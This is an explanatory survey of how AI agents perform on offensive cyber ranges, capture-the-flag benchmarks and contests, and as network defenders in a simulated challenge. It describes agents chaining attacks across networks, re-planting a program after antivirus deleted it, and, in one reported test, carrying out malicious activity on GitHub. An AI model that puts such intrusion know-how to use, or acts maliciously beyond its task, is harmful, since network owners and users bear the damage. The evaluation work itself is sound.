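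Folkerts and colleagues also found that scores rose log-linearly with the number of tokens used at run time, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps, with no sign of levelling off up to 100 million tokens. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised scores by up to 59%. An operator can get this improvement with a larger budget and no special skill.

But log-linear growth soon becomes expensive. With ten times the tokens, Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps but was still 16 short of the end. If the trend had continued, finishing would have taken roughly another 400-fold increase, to about 40 billion tokens per attempt. AISI puts the price of a 100-million-token run at $85, so at that rate one attempt would have cost more than $30,000. Two months later, a newer model finished the range on the original budget.

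### What the extra tokens pay for

An evaluator can use a large token budget on several short attempts or on one long one. Several attempts raise the chance that one succeeds by luck. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that a long attempt gives the agent room to explore, notice a mistake and go back. This matters more for a chain of attacks than for a single puzzle, because an agent that starts again loses every machine it has captured. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones on less than 30 million tokens, so three fresh attempts at 10 million each could not have replaced one long attempt.

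AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* says that older models' performance levelled off early in long attempts because they lost track of the situation, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches. Deng and colleagues saw much the same weaknesses in 2023. From about November 2025, new models could make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allowed. About 8% of AISI's puzzles were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

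The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. By AISI's figures, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. A tight token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the best models' time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14.

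Extra tokens seem to help most where an agent can check its own work. Hacking suits this well because the agent can test a stolen password by trying it on the next machine. Past some point, though, more tokens mostly prolong attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal error or met a problem it cannot solve.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

If a plan has 32 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the plan is p^32.

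| Chance of success per step | Chance of completing 7 steps | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

On single puzzles, a model that succeeds 95% of the time looks nearly as good as one that succeeds 99% of the time, but it finishes the long chain about a quarter as often. By the same formula, raising the success rate per step only slightly, from 96.3% to 98.4%, doubles the share of attempts completed from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10.

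Real attempts don't follow this formula closely. An agent with a 96.3% success rate per step would complete 18 steps on average, including the attempts it finishes. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its seven failed attempts must have averaged nearly 18 steps, while the formula predicts about 12. Ten attempts are too few to be sure, but such a model probably completes the early steps almost every time and fails at a few hard ones later. The estimates of expert time also support this explanation.

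Retries make a bigger difference. If each try at a step succeeds 70% of the time, an agent with one try per step has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of completing 32 steps. If the agent can tell when a try has failed and may make up to three, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3^3 = 0.973, and the chance of completing all 32 rises to 42%. Allowing more retries is probably a large part of how a bigger token budget helps.

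The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. An agent may keep repeating a failed move with small changes, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in tests by Mamun and colleagues. Some failures also can't be undone, such as crashing the only service through which the agent could reach the next machine.

Alternative routes help in a similar way. If two independent routes lead to the same machine and each has a 50% chance of working, there is a 75% chance that at least one works. A range built around one intended route may offer fewer alternatives than a large real network, and in that respect may be harder to attack.

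### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer releases a model's weights, others can remove its safeguards and nobody can withdraw it. The delay before open-weight models match the best closed ones gives defenders time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this delay at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model released four months earlier on puzzles, but only one released seven months earlier on the ranges. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long attack.

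Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed in July. CAISI, which tested it jointly with AISI, reports that it reached step 17 on average and completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. AISI had reported the first completion by any model about three months earlier. Kimi K3's average was about level with that of Opus 4.6, which was then five months old. The leading American models were averaging 28.5 steps by then, and the best had completed 7 attempts in 10.

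Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, the DeepSeek model did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older.

### Separate evidence from Fudan

AISI keeps its ranges private, so other groups can't easily check its results. AgentCyberRange, an open set of networks that Liu and colleagues built at Fudan University, provides separate evidence, and the agents did less well on it. Given only an entry point, GPT-5.5 with Codex captured 31.7% of the targets in an average attempt and 43.9% at least once in three attempts. The other five systems averaged between 5.7% and 15.0%. Even with a map of the network and a list of known flaws, GPT-5.5 reached only 46.3%.

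GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues stopped every attempt after 500 actions or two hours, which is very little for an attack of this length. Only 43 of the 156 machines in their networks are on a useful attack route, and agents spent much of their effort on the other 113, which are distractions.

Results varied widely between the eight networks and between attempts on the same one. The best agents captured nearly everything in some networks but never got beyond the entry point in others. GPT-5.5 failed to break into a vulnerable service with a ready-made attack tool in one attempt, but got in during another by writing its own attack.

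An attack chain can break between steps, even after agents have done the technically hard part. In one case, agents broke into a company's internal wiki but never searched it systematically, so they missed the password to the company's source code repository. The code contained a flaw that would have let them into the next machine.

A second set of tasks in AgentCyberRange, covering 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, measures the effect of length directly. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. On average, its success rate fell by about a quarter with each additional interaction, though deeper flaws may also be harder in other ways.

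### Stronger locks, but no guards

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower contain no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The Fudan networks did have antivirus software, and when it deleted a program an agent had planted, the agent altered the program and regained its foothold. Agents also repeatedly touched decoys and triggered warnings in the logs, which could have exposed them to anyone monitoring a real network.

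AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes the institute's next range, Zero Energy, a company network with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. The agent starts with no login and must gain administrator control of the research department's Windows systems. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

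GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The designers had not built in an attack route, so the models had to work one out. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

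The test was easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services directly, without breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. Unlike most organisations' networks, the test network was small and used no cloud services. The models had no internet access during the test. In July, agents in another AISI test that allowed internet access had carried out malicious activity on GitHub.

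Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines but had no security team, human or AI, to respond to alerts. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that a model could evade a capable team. But Help Net Security also quotes him as saying that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks unaided. He expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027.

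When nobody is defending, an agent can retry a failed step without risking being stopped. In the earlier example, an agent with a 70% chance per try and up to three tries per step completed all 32 steps 42% of the time. Suppose that each try, successful or not, also has a 2% chance of alerting somebody who ends the intrusion. The agent then completes the chain only 17% of the time. The 2% is invented, and measuring the real figure would require a range with a live defender, which RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* urges evaluators to use.

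## Choosing targets, persisting and giving up

Even when nobody is defending, each retry uses time and tokens that an agent could have spent elsewhere. In a jeopardy-style contest, most of the strategy is deciding which puzzles to spend them on, because a team can't tell in advance which of the dozens it can solve.

Suppose an agent has two puzzles left and works in one-hour attempts. A cryptography puzzle is worth 300 points. The agent sees a 50% chance that this puzzle is within its abilities, and if it is, each attempt has a 60% chance of success. A web puzzle is worth 100 points, and the agent is sure that this one is within its abilities, again with a 60% chance of success per attempt. An hour on cryptography earns 300 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 90 points on average, and an hour on the web puzzle earns 100 × 0.6 = 60, so the agent should start with cryptography.

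The attempt fails. Failure was certain if the puzzle is beyond the agent and had a 40% chance if it isn't, so the agent should lower its estimate:

chance that the puzzle is within its abilities = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 2/7

Another hour on cryptography is now worth 300 × 2/7 × 0.6, or about 51 points, so the agent should switch to the web puzzle. After solving that, it should return to cryptography, where it can still expect to gain about 51 points in an hour. If the failed hour had revealed half of a key, the estimate might have risen, and staying would have been right.

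### Forty services at once

*CTFExplorer* was built to test this kind of decision. It puts 40 web puzzles from past contests and training sites on one machine, each running as a separate service. The agent gets no descriptions or list of flaws, and has to scan the machine to find out what is there.

The benchmark also records how an agent got to a flag, or how far it got without one. With each finding, an agent must state how deep it has gone into the service, on a five-level scale from identifying the service to demonstrating a successful attack. It must also label the evidence, for instance as a raw observation, an untested guess or a confirmed fact. The software can link each finding to the earlier ones that led to it, including those on other services. After the session, a judge compares the log with a reference solution and marks each stage of the attack as covered, partly covered or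 missed.

| Model | Services processed | Flags submitted | Correct flags | Average rounds per service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 13 | 11 | 315 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40 | 8 | 8 | 116 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 7 | 7 | 230 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31 | 8 | 7 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29 | 7 | 5 | 114 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40 | 7 | 5 | 346 |

Gemini 3 Pro captured the most flags and used nearly eight times as many rounds per service as Opus 4.5. More rounds did not always lead to more flags, since Qwen 3.5 used even more rounds than Gemini and captured fewer than half as many flags. The study leaves repeated runs to future work, so the differences among the other five models could easily be due to chance. It also reports an "exploration efficiency" of 64.5% for Gemini. If that measure is solved targets divided by explored ones, the figure must be a mistake, because Gemini solved 11 of 40,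 or 27.5%.

Most models probed many services at first and later attacked fewer in more depth. Gemini kept making progress on many services at once, while DeepSeek got far on only selected ones. But the scaffold determined much of this pattern. It queues every service it finds, sends teams of agents to attack several in parallel, and moves on to the next batch when they finish, with a fixed budget for each service. The model chooses how to attack a service and whether to request more budget, but has little control over which service comes next. The results are therefore better evidence about persistence than about setting priorities.

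Two additional puzzles tested whether agents would break into a public service and then use it to reach an internal one that they could not reach otherwise. No model captured more than two of the five flags.

A further experiment gives the clearest evidence of wasted effort. The researchers varied each agent's budget and how many agents could try a service one after another. The agent counts in the last column are calculated from the averages they report.

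| Model | Limit per service | Services "solved", of 40 | Agents used | Agents used on dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 agents at $0.15 | 25 | 152 | 122 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 agents at $0.30 | 22 | 105 | 78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 agents at $1.00 | 24 | 92 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 agents at $0.15 | 10 | 296 | 279 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 agents at $0.30 | 10 | 173 | 154 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 agents at $1.00 | 15 | 119 | 95 |

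"Solved" almost certainly has a looser meaning here than capturing a correct flag, since GPT-5.2 captured only seven flags in the main test. Any search that stops when it succeeds will spend most of its effort on failed attempts, so the last column looks worse than it is.

More importantly, the later agents added little. In the first row, the 25 solved services took 30 agents, so at least 20 of them needed only the first agent. The 112 agents that took over after an earlier one had failed solved at most five services between them. A first agent thus succeeded at least half the time, and a later one at most once in 22 tries. For Opus 4.5 under the same limits, 256 follow-up agents solved at most seven services. The estimated chance of success falls as it did in the two-puzzle example, but much more steeply, and a scaffold that stopped after two or three agents would have solved almost as many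 services.

On one service, however, five agents failed and the sixth succeeded after the scaffold's critic suggested an approach no agent had tried. More often, later agents largely repeated the exploration of earlier ones. Continuing after a failure is probably worthwhile mainly when the agent has a new idea to test.

### Credit for getting part of the way

A benchmark that counts only flags gives the same score to an agent that stopped one step short and one that never started. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepRed, a benchmark built at Delft University of Technology that gives partial credit on ten practice machines of low to moderate difficulty. For each machine, the researchers turned a published solution into a list of checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining a first foothold. One language model summarises the agent's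 log, and another decides which checkpoints the agent passed. The best pair of models agreed with human graders fairly well (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Each of ten models had three runs on each machine, with at most 60 steps per run. GPT-5.1 Codex Max passed 35% of checkpoints on average. The next best, MiniMax-M1, passed 22%, and the weakest passed 5%.

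Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that agents do well on common patterns of attack and badly on unusual ones, but the scores fit this only roughly. The models' average score was highest, at 25%, on a machine with a familiar route from a website to administrator's rights. It was lowest, at 10%, on a machine that required a long search for hidden directories and the recovery of a login key, and next lowest, at 13%, on one with disguised file names and a misconfigured file server. But the models also averaged only 15% on two machines with a conventional web entry point.

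The agents' logs show that some gave up too early. Grok Code Fast 1 used only 23 of its 60 steps on average and passed 12% of checkpoints. Other agents kept going without making progress, repeating commands that had already failed or starting again from the beginning. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps. Many had to redo work because they hadn't saved intermediate results. Some gained an ordinary user's access and then searched for the flag without trying to obtain the administrator rights they needed to read it.

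The 35% is out of date as a measure of agents' ability. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and a price limit of $5 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens excluded the most expensive ones. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 language models had solved almost every binary-exploitation puzzle in the qualifier of DiceCTF, one of the harder contests. GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved AISI's Zero Energy range. DeepRed's account of how agents waste their steps may stay accurate for longer than its scores, but nobody has published DeepRed results for the newest models.

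### Agents on the same scoreboard as people

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic entered its model Claude in several contests. Claude solved 19 of 20 puzzles in one of them and came 30th of 161 teams, but in the harder PlaidCTF it solved none.

Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest allowed a much larger comparison. It ran for 72 hours in November 2025 and had 36 puzzles in nine subject areas. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted ones that attempted at least one puzzle. The AI-assisted teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the human-only rate. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio fell to 1.69.

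AI-assisted teams had their largest advantage over human-only teams on puzzles of medium difficulty. Their advantage was smaller on the hardest puzzles, three of which no AI-assisted team solved, and larger in secure coding and blockchain than in reverse engineering. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times as fast as the best human-only teams, but one human team solved all 36 puzzles while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

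These results don't isolate the agents' contribution, because teams chose whether to use one. Suppose that agents are useless, that serious teams solve 12 puzzles each and that casual teams solve none. If 80% of AI-assisted teams are serious but only 25% of human-only teams are, AI-assisted teams average 9.6 puzzles and human-only teams average 3, a ratio of 3.2. These numbers are invented, but in the real contest about 54% of human-only teams solved nothing, compared with 27% of AI-assisted teams.

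Comparing only the top teams removes most casual entrants, so the ratio of 1.69 is better evidence that agents help, though it may still reflect who adopts them. The contrast between 36 and 32 has a different weakness. There were eight times as many human-only teams, and the best of 958 teams will tend to beat the best of 120 even if the two groups are equally good.

People also supervised the agents at NeuroGrid. If a person tells an agent to drop a puzzle after an hour, the scoreboard lists the result under an AI-assisted team, even though the person made the strategic decision.

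Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark shows how strong the selection can be. Pogorelec reports that 54 teams registered agent accounts, including 17 of the top 25, and that those accounts produced 4.2% of all submitted flags. Between 2024 and 2026, the median time at which teams solved a puzzle fell from about 26 hours into the contest to just under 14, but the puzzles and the competing teams also changed. ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) reports that the company says its findings do not establish that AI made teams perform better. The company also argues that a human operator still has to choose the path. This may be true, but the company trains human operators and so has a commercial interest in the claim.

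An agent that competes alone is easier to interpret. An autonomous "AI Hacker" took part as a guest in the July 2026 final of Codegate, a South Korean contest. *Mind against machine* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that KAIST, a Korean research university, built the agent with the contest's organisers. It came 18th in the general division (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). This was one agent in one contest, and an agent built around a stronger model might have placed much higher.

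The main DEF CON contest of 2026 can't settle the matter either. Its qualifier drew 686 teams and restricted AI-only solving with a scoring penalty, while the 12 finalists could use AI however they liked, according to 이, in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록*. The final ranking therefore compares combinations of people, models and money.

### How much of the play people steer

Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, tried to separate these combinations at a student contest called CSAW. Teams in the contest's 2025 standard track had ten days for 16 puzzles. They could direct a model in conversation, build an agent that ran without help, or mix the two. Each team had to submit its conversation logs or the agent's full record.

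| Way of working | Teams | Average puzzles solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person directs the model | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Agent runs alone | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Mixed | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

In reverse engineering, the agents running alone solved nothing, while the mixed teams solved 44% on average. On web puzzles, the agents solved 50% and the mixed teams 33%. People may add more where a puzzle requires making sense of an unfamiliar program, but that is a guess. Five teams are far too few to rank the methods, and a team able to build an agent probably knew more to begin with.

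A "human-directed" solution can contain very little human strategy. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify 48 logged conversations in which a person was supposedly in charge. In 29 of them, the person mostly asked for the next step or the whole solution, and these conversations averaged fewer than two exchanges. Only one person planned the attack and used the model mainly to carry it out. Human reviewers agreed with 12 of the 15 classifications they checked.

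The organisers threw out a supposedly autonomous run because somebody had added a prompt that named the flaw and explained how to exploit it. After that prompt, the agent's record looked like independent work.

People can still make strategic choices before a contest that forbids steering agents during a run. AI Village's *HalCTF*, an agents-only event at DEF CON in 2026, had such a rule. The first team to solve a puzzle got the most points for it, and some puzzles lost value with each further solve, so it helped to attack quickly solvable targets early. SK Shieldus, a South Korean security company, finished fifth of about 200 teams. Its staff matched models to types of puzzle and set the order of attack by points and difficulty, according to 서울신문's *SK쉴더스 EQST, 글로벌 AI 보안 역량 입증…데프콘34 AI CTF서 글로벌 5위* (2026). At the same conference's car-hacking contest, the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT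 (2026) beat 83 teams, by its own account, by running several agents in parallel while its researchers decided what to do next.

A team with enough money can work on many puzzles at once, so it does not have to choose which to try first. Macaulay and colleagues, who run a student competition programme at the University of Warwick, built an agent that started a separate solver for every puzzle in a beginners' contest. It solved 20 puzzles in under ten minutes. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a winning team that ran several models in parallel, with a fast, cheap one finishing the easy puzzles and a slower one reasoning longest. A coordinating model passed discoveries between them and, when one got stuck, sent it a new prompt with anything useful the others had found. How such a team divides its effort still matters on the hardest puzzles.

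### Whether agents spoil the contests

Players disagree about whether AI models belong in contests. Macaulay and colleagues found that some regard a model as one more tool, like a debugger or a search engine, while others call it cheating because it does the reasoning that capturing a flag is supposed to prove. Some would allow AI in beginners' events but not in qualifiers, and some object only to secret use. Players also complain about the cost, and one team reportedly spent about $8,000 on model use at a single event in October 2025.

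Macaulay and colleagues argue that the dispute can't be settled until organisers say what a contest is for. Organisers have no reason to ban agents if the aim is to find the fastest route to a flag, but they do if the aim is to train or rank people. This framing is sensible, but it doesn't help organisers who have chosen to rank people and can't see whether contestants are using agents at home.

RITSEC, a student contest in the United States held online in 2026, let players ask a model to explain a concept but tried to enforce a ban on giving it the puzzles. The organisers disqualified over 100 of about 800 teams, according to *ritsec 2026* by sylvie (2026), who led the puzzle design. Most had submitted plausible-looking flags that a model had guessed. Of the 36 participating teams from the world's top 50, the organisers disqualified all but eight. Employees of Anthropic apparently ran one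 of the disqualified teams, and employees of the Chinese developer Z.ai another. Somebody at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and promised new safeguards.

These disqualifications also give reason to doubt that "human-only" teams in other online contests worked without AI. If some human-only teams at NeuroGrid secretly used models, the measured ratios understate the difference that AI makes, whereas self-selection would make them overstate it.

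A ban is easier to enforce when everyone is in one room. LakeCTF, run at the Swiss university EPFL, forbade all generative AI, including automatic code completion. Its policy document, *The no-LLM policy*, argues that the best way to compete had become improving one's agent instead of learning a subject, and that beginners lose interest when their peers have a model solve everything. A founder of the contest told EPFL that players' enthusiasm for the ban had surprised the organisers, but people who chose to attend such an event are not a neutral sample.

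Other contests have separated teams by their use of AI. UMassCTF (2026) offered the same puzzles in a regular division and an "Old Fashioned" one for people who miss playing without agents. KalmarCTF gave teams that declared little use of AI their own scoreboard. Because it carried no prizes, teams had no incentive to lie about their AI use, but they also had much less reason to enter.

There is good evidence that agents have made online rankings a poor measure of human skill, most clearly at RITSEC. The evidence that they stop people from learning is weaker. One of the three people Macaulay and colleagues interviewed had planned to take up cryptography but didn't bother once a model could do it for him. But the paper also describes a newcomer who would probably have given up on a puzzle if a model hadn't explained the type of problem, which gave the newcomer something to work with.

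OtterSec, a regular contest sponsor, describes jeopardy-style contests as pay-to-win in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026). It is backing fewer of them and has committed $100,000 to keeping contests competitive, including through new formats.

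## How a defending agent decides what to do

An attacker that gives up on one service can move to another, but a defender has to protect every machine at once, usually without knowing which ones an intruder controls. It has to judge from alerts, many of which come from ordinary work. The strongest countermeasures also disrupt legitimate users. Wiping a machine and restoring it from a clean copy removes an intruder, but nobody can use the machine until the restore finishes.

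### When restoring a machine is worth it

Suppose a defender suspects that somebody has broken into an accounts PC. If the defender restores the PC, it loses 5 points for lost work, whether or not an intruder is there. If it leaves an intruder in place, it loses 20 points. When the probability of an intruder is b, a defender that leaves the PC alone loses 20b points on average, so restoring the PC is better if b is above 5/20, or 25%.

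The defender estimates b from alerts. Suppose that 2% of machines are compromised, and that on a given day an alarm goes off on 75% of compromised machines and 5% of clean ones. After one alert, the estimate is just under the threshold:

b = (0.02 × 0.75) / (0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.23

A second, independent alert raises it to 0.82.

The defender may also be able to examine the machine first. If an examination deducts 1 point and always gives the right answer, the defender loses that point plus another 5 if it finds an intruder. Its average loss is 1 + 5b, where b is the probability that an intruder is present.

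| Evidence | Chance of compromise | Cost of leaving it alone | Cost of restoring it | Cost of examining it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 2% | **0.4** | 5 | 1.1 |
| One alert | 23% | 4.7 | 5 | **2.2** |
| Two alerts | 82% | 16.4 | **5** | 5.1 |

The defender should therefore do nothing at first, examine the PC after one alert and restore it after two. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) shows that the best recovery strategy also has this threshold form in a more general model, where the defender updates its estimate for each machine over time. The threshold depends on the penalties. If restoring the PC carried a 15-point penalty and the defender could not examine it, the threshold would be 75%.

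### Five defenders on one network

CAGE Challenge 4, which opened in February 2024, runs on CybORG, the simulator also used for CAGE Challenge 2. Its organisers are defence researchers from several countries working together in The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP). Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that a single trained defender copes poorly with a large network, so the new challenge uses a team of defenders.

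TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* describes a simulated military base network with eight zones, each with 4 to 16 machines. Four defenders protect one zone each, a fifth protects the three zones of the headquarters, and nobody protects the contractor's zone, where the attacker starts. The attacker can never lose its foothold there, so the defenders can't win by evicting it once.

Every machine also has a simulated user, who works locally or connects to services elsewhere. Users occasionally let an attacker in by opening a phishing email. Each user action has a 1% chance of raising a false alert, so a 500-step game could produce a few hundred of them. Real attacks don't always raise alerts. A fast scan of a machine raises one 75% of the time, while a slow scan takes three times as long but raises one 25% of the time.

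| Defender's action | Effect | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects alerts (this also happens automatically) | 1 |
| Analyse | Looks for malicious files on one machine | 2 |
| Deploy decoy | Sets up a fake service that raises an alert if an attacker touches it | 2 |
| Remove | Stops processes already flagged as malicious | 3 |
| Restore | Returns a machine to a clean state | 5 |
| Block or allow traffic | Closes or opens the connection to another zone | 1 |
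| Sleep | Does nothing | 1 |

Each defender sees only its own part of the network. At each step, it can send the others an eight-bit message, and TTCP lets the entrants decide what the bits mean.

The team starts at zero and can only lose points. It loses them when users can't work or can't reach a service, when they use a compromised service, and when the attacker disrupts a machine. The penalties change as the base moves from planning to one mission and then another. In one zone, the team loses 1 point for a failed piece of work during planning but 10 during the mission that depends on it. Restoring a machine there during that mission could lose the team 50 points, because its user can't work on it for five steps. The penalty for an attacker's disruption also rises from 1 to 10, so the team risks ten times the penalty whether it restores a machine needlessly or leaves an attacker in place.

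### Language models against trained programs

Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested language models in this game in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*. The researchers, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, received funding and model credits from OpenAI, which made most of the models.

The software turns a defender's view into a few lines of text covering the mission phase, the defender's last action and its result, the other defenders' messages, and any suspicious events. The model replies with one action and a reason for it. Each message between defenders has eight bits. The first five, one for each defender, show whose zones suspicious activity came from. The next two give the level of compromise in the sender's own zone, and the last shows whether the sender is busy. With the defenders numbered from 0 to 4, the message 01000101 means that the sender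 has seen suspicious activity from defender 1's zone, has an intruder with ordinary user access in its own zone, and is still carrying out an action.

The rival team used reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a game many times and gradually favours the choices that score well. Castro and colleagues retrained KEEP, a published defender from the company Cybermonic, to use the same messages. Both teams faced several scripted attackers, including a stealthy one and one that focused on disruption. They played two games of 500 steps in each condition.

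| Team | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Five language-model defenders (GPT-4o-mini) | −2,547 | 499 |
| Five trained defenders (KEEP) | −493 | 96 |

Against the attacker that concentrated on disruption, the language-model team did worse than a team that did nothing. Castro and colleagues object that the reward mostly measures availability, while many real attackers steal data or gain control without interrupting anything. This criticism is fair, but keeping services available is half of a defender's job, and this team's actions made availability worse.

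In mixed teams, one language model protected the headquarters and four KEEP defenders protected the other zones. OpenAI's o3-mini did best in the headquarters role. GPT-4o-mini did worst of the OpenAI models but was the fastest.

### An uneven match

A gap of more than 2,000 points is too large to be luck, even with so few games, but the two teams had prepared very differently. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) examined KEEP's published training code, and according to a comment in that code, training stops helping after about 50,000 games. The language models had never played. Castro and colleagues also withheld the reward from the models and didn't tell them this was a game, because they wanted to see how a model would behave in a realistic incident. GPT-4o-mini therefore couldn't know that the same interruption carried a penalty ten times as large in one phase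 as in another.

Castro and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini for the full team largely because it was fast, and the prompt may have further hurt its performance. In preliminary tests, the model scored −2,888 with plain instructions, −3,219 when they added examples, and −3,810 when they also gave it the role of a security expert. They used the third prompt because it helped the other two models. The differences may be noise, but they give no reason to think GPT-4o-mini had its best prompt.

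The model also had almost no memory. To save tokens, each request contained only the standing instructions and the current view, so the model could not combine evidence over time. In the accounts PC example, this defender would treat the second alert as if it were the first, so it would examine the machine again when it should restore it.

Finally, Castro and colleagues left the Sleep and Monitor actions out of the prompt to keep the models active, but this meant the defender couldn't choose to wait.

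The experiment is good evidence that a small model with no memory and no training for CAGE 4 plays it badly, but weak evidence about language models in general. KEEP's advantage may also be limited to this simulator and reward, which it was trained for.

The language-model defenders were also much slower. An experiment took 45 seconds with trained defenders and 4,705 seconds with GPT-4o-mini. The official contest allows three hours for 100 games, or under two minutes per game, while the language-model team needed at least 39 minutes per game. But each decision took only one or two seconds, which might be fast enough on a real network, where restoring a machine takes much longer.

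### Do the stated reasons explain the choices?

Castro and colleagues argue that language models have an advantage over trained programs because they can explain themselves. To study those explanations, they took the 499 reasons o3-mini gave in one game as part of a mixed team and used software to sort them into four groups by similarity of wording.

| Situation the model described | Usual choice | Decisions |
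|---|---|---|
| Nothing suspicious | Deploy a decoy or analyse a machine | 202 |
| Repeated low-level alerts, or a warning from another defender | Analyse, or remove malicious processes | 103 |
| An earlier decoy or analysis had failed | Analyse to find out why | 93 |
| A decoy was still being set up | Analyse to check on it | 101 |

The last two groups contain 194 decisions, or 39% of the total. In those cases the model mainly responded to the results of its own earlier actions, not to the attacker.

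The model strongly favoured decoys and analysis, and it avoided Restore. Castro and colleagues suspect that it avoided Restore because the prompt warned that this action disrupts users. That is a simpler explanation than that the model was weighing the disruption to users, as a careful defender should. Wording clearly affected other choices. Before the researchers defined Remove, the model interpreted it as disconnecting a machine.

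Some of the model's reasons also contained mistakes. It attributed a message from defender 3 to defender 4, misread levels of compromise, and sometimes changed what an action meant. A reason based on a misread message may still be the true cause of a choice, but grouping reasons by their wording can't show whether they caused anything. A better test would be to change the fact that the model cites and see whether its choice changes. For example, if the model says it removed a process because defender 3 sent a warning, the researchers could run the same step without the warning. If the model still chooses Remove, its choice did not depend on the warning.

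Castro and colleagues conclude that the models reasoned much like a team of security operators, but the study had no human team for comparison. The models' explanations were still useful for finding faults, because they revealed the confusion over messages and definitions, which a programmer can fix. For KEEP, the researchers had to use counts of its actions to guess why it acted as it did.

### What a CAGE 4 score measures

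Those counts are unreliable. In November 2026, Rice and colleagues at the Rochester Institute of Technology published an audit of CAGE 4 that compared the actions defenders submitted with those the simulator carried out. A Restore takes five steps, and under the rules a defender must wait until its action is finished. If it submits another action in the meantime, the simulator discards the new action without an error message and records a Sleep. The simulator also deducts one point for every Restore submitted, including discarded ones, a penalty missing from the published reward tables.

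KEEP checks whether it is busy before it acts, which avoids penalties for Restore actions that never run. When Rice and colleagues switched the check off, KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −287, almost entirely because of these penalties. The average score of H-MARL Expert, another trained defender, fell from −136 to −282. The penalties caused that entire drop, since H-MARL Expert executed the same actions with and without the check in all 100 games.

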